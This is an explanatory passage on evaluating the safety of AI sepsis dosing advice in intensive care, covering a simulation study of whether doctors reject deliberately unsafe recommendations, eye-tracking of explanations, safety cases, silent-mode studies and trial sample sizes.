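In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether doctors catch dangerous recommendations. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed both drugs for the next hour, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the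 recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each doctor, but told the doctors that the system had done well on past records. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The article's abstract says that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes those who let the dose through and asked for a senior opinion. In the barrier model, with training at 0.881, 83% detection leaves 20 hazards per 1,000 and 92% leaves 10. Hazards fall to 10 only if a senior doctor is available and rejects the dose. Some requests for a senior opinion were also unrelated to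 the danger, since doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice.

Junior doctors, those with under five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. But juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70% compared with 28%), so a hospital that let them use such a system at night without a senior on call would lose much of this protection.

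Doctors can reject an unsafe dose and still be influenced by it. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Doctors can also accept part of a recommendation. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* describes a separate study in which 24 clinicians thought aloud while using an interface to the AI Clinician. They ignored the advice, relied on it, considered it or negotiated with it. A safety test should therefore record the final dose as well as whether the doctor rejected the recommendation.

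A colleague's opinion can also push a doctor towards a dangerous dose, although Jia and colleagues list nurses who raise concerns with the doctor as an existing safeguard. In one unsafe case per doctor in this experiment, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the dose then accepted it.

The 83% rate is probably higher than doctors would achieve in practice. The unsafe doses were deliberately extreme, and in a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. The 848 mL of fluid that a rebuilt AI Clinician recommended for the woman recovering from bypass surgery would be much harder to spot. The doctors also had no time pressure, and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe. The retrained AI Clinician's recommendations were dangerous at only 1.9% of decision points, so a doctor on a ward might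 see dozens of acceptable recommendations before a bad one.

At that rate, 1,000 recommendations would include 19 dangerous ones. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would reject 16 of these and 284 of the others. Only about one rejection in 19 would prevent a dangerous dose, and patients would lose whatever benefit the other 284 rejected recommendations offered.

### Whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice

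During the simulation, the screen also showed four explanations:

- how much better the policy rated its dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five measurements that mattered most
- the three past cases with the most influence on the policy

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues analysed the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could track. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations did not differ significantly, averaging 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice. The doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often either, so they seem to have recognised the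 dose as wrong without investigating why the computer had suggested it.

This is weak evidence against explanations. The sample was too small to detect a moderate effect, and every doctor saw all four explanations, so there was no comparison group without them. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so their content could not help doctors recognise an unsafe dose. A better test would randomise doctors to see an explanation or none, and generate each explanation from the dose shown.

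### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. England's National Health Service (NHS) requires one for health IT systems. Jia and colleagues drafted one for their policy, whose overall claim is that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors "is controlled". They based the argument on six barriers: clinician training and procedures, the infusion pump, evaluation of the model, its design, the choice of patient data, and interpretability. They completed the argument only for sudden vasopressor changes and left fluids and the other hazards for later, so their draft is a template for a full safety case.

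Before doctors see a policy's advice at the bedside, a full case would have to show at least four things.

- **The policy rarely recommends a dangerous dose for the hospital's current patients.** The count should be separate for each hazard.
- **The policy receives correct data.** Habli and colleagues point out that electronic records miss some fluid losses, such as sweat. A policy could therefore recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor can see is waterlogged.
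- **The doctors who will use it catch dangerous advice under working conditions.** The test should include doses that resemble common practice.
- **Staff can detect harm and switch the system off.** Someone must also update the case as treatments and doctors' behaviour change.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that systems should have stronger evidence behind them when their actions are more immediate and harder to reverse. Vasopressors act within minutes, so a system that recommends them should have close to the strongest evidence, even when a doctor makes the final decision.

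An AI system's treatment plans can resemble doctors' plans and still be unsafe. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* is a protocol for asking 350 critical care clinicians whether they can tell an AI system's treatment plans from those of real clinicians. Under the protocol, failure to tell them apart would count as a strong early signal of safety. That result would offer reassurance that the system avoids bizarre doses, but a system that overloaded patients with fluid as often as doctors do could also pass.

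### Silent-mode and bedside tests

There appear to be no published results from a bedside, silent-mode or other prospective test of a sepsis dosing policy in 2025 or 2026. In silent mode, also called shadow mode, a policy runs on current patients' data but the treating doctors don't see its advice. A silent test can reveal faulty data feeds and dangerous recommendations without exposing patients to them, but it can't show whether doctors would follow the advice.

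*Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a registry entry from Imperial College London, describes a silent-mode study of 15 patients in two NHS trusts. With 13 time windows per patient, the study would produce about 195 recommendations. Even if none were dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, not far below the 1.9% in the retrained policy's training data. The study can therefore check that the software works, but it is too small to establish that dangerous advice is rare.

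Imperial College London planned a follow-up, *AI Clinician XP2*, to test the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, between February and June 2023. According to its registry entry, the team had already done the silent-mode study, and the bedside test was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. The entry was last updated in February 2023, and the study's status is now unknown.

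Researchers have run randomised trials of other AI tools for sepsis. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes one that switched on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. The main treatment outcome was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other, and the alert had no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial of feedback from a language model on whether doctors followed a sepsis protocol, with 66 physicians and 301 patients. These trials show that hospitals can randomise such tools, but neither tested a policy that recommends doses.

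### A trial that could detect less harm

A trial could randomly assign intensive care units to show doctors the constrained policy's advice or to continue as usual. Randomising individual patients would be simpler, but doctors who learned from the policy might then treat the comparison patients differently. Doctors in both groups would first enter a dose, as in Jia and colleagues' workflow, so that only the advice differed. Showing a third group the unconstrained policy's advice would isolate the effect of the constraint, but an ethics committee might refuse to allow advice known to be more dangerous. In that case, the trial could run the unconstrained policy without showing doctors its advice, to measure how often the constraint changes a recommendation.

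The main outcome could be death within 90 days, or the number of days alive and out of hospital by day 90, which *ARISE FLUIDS* (2026) used in a trial of fluids and early vasopressors. Counting days also captures long illness in patients who survive. Assessors who don't know which group a patient is in should record disturbed heart rhythms, loss of blood supply, fluid in the lungs and kidney support. Researchers should also count the dangerous doses patients actually received.

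A fall in dangerous doses is much easier to detect than a fall in deaths. Doctors in the AI Clinician's data gave each patient an average of about 0.28 dangerous doses over 13 windows. The table shows the total number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, assuming that each dangerous dose raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points and that 22.5% of patients die under usual care.

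| Dangerous doses prevented | Fall in deaths (percentage points) | Patients needed to detect fewer dangerous doses | Patients needed to detect fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.17 | about 6,500 | about 1.9 million |
| 25% | 0.35 | about 1,400 | about 440,000 |
| 50% | 0.7 | about 300 | about 110,000 |

A trial would need about 27,000 patients to show that a system reduced deaths, even if the system prevented every dangerous dose. CLASSIC and CLOVERS each enrolled fewer than 1,600. As in those trials, the many patients who never receive a dangerous dose dilute the effect. Randomising whole units would require even more patients, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial would need three times as many patients.

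A more efficient trial would enrol a patient only when the doctor enters a dose that breaks a safety rule, then randomly show or withhold a warning. Suppose 40% of these patients die under usual care and the warning leads doctors to choose a safer dose half the time. Mortality would fall by 2.5 percentage points, and the trial would need about 12,000 patients. It would test only the safety rule, not the rest of the policy. This design would suit fluid overload, where doctors differ in practice, better than severe low blood pressure, where withholding a warning would be hard to defend.
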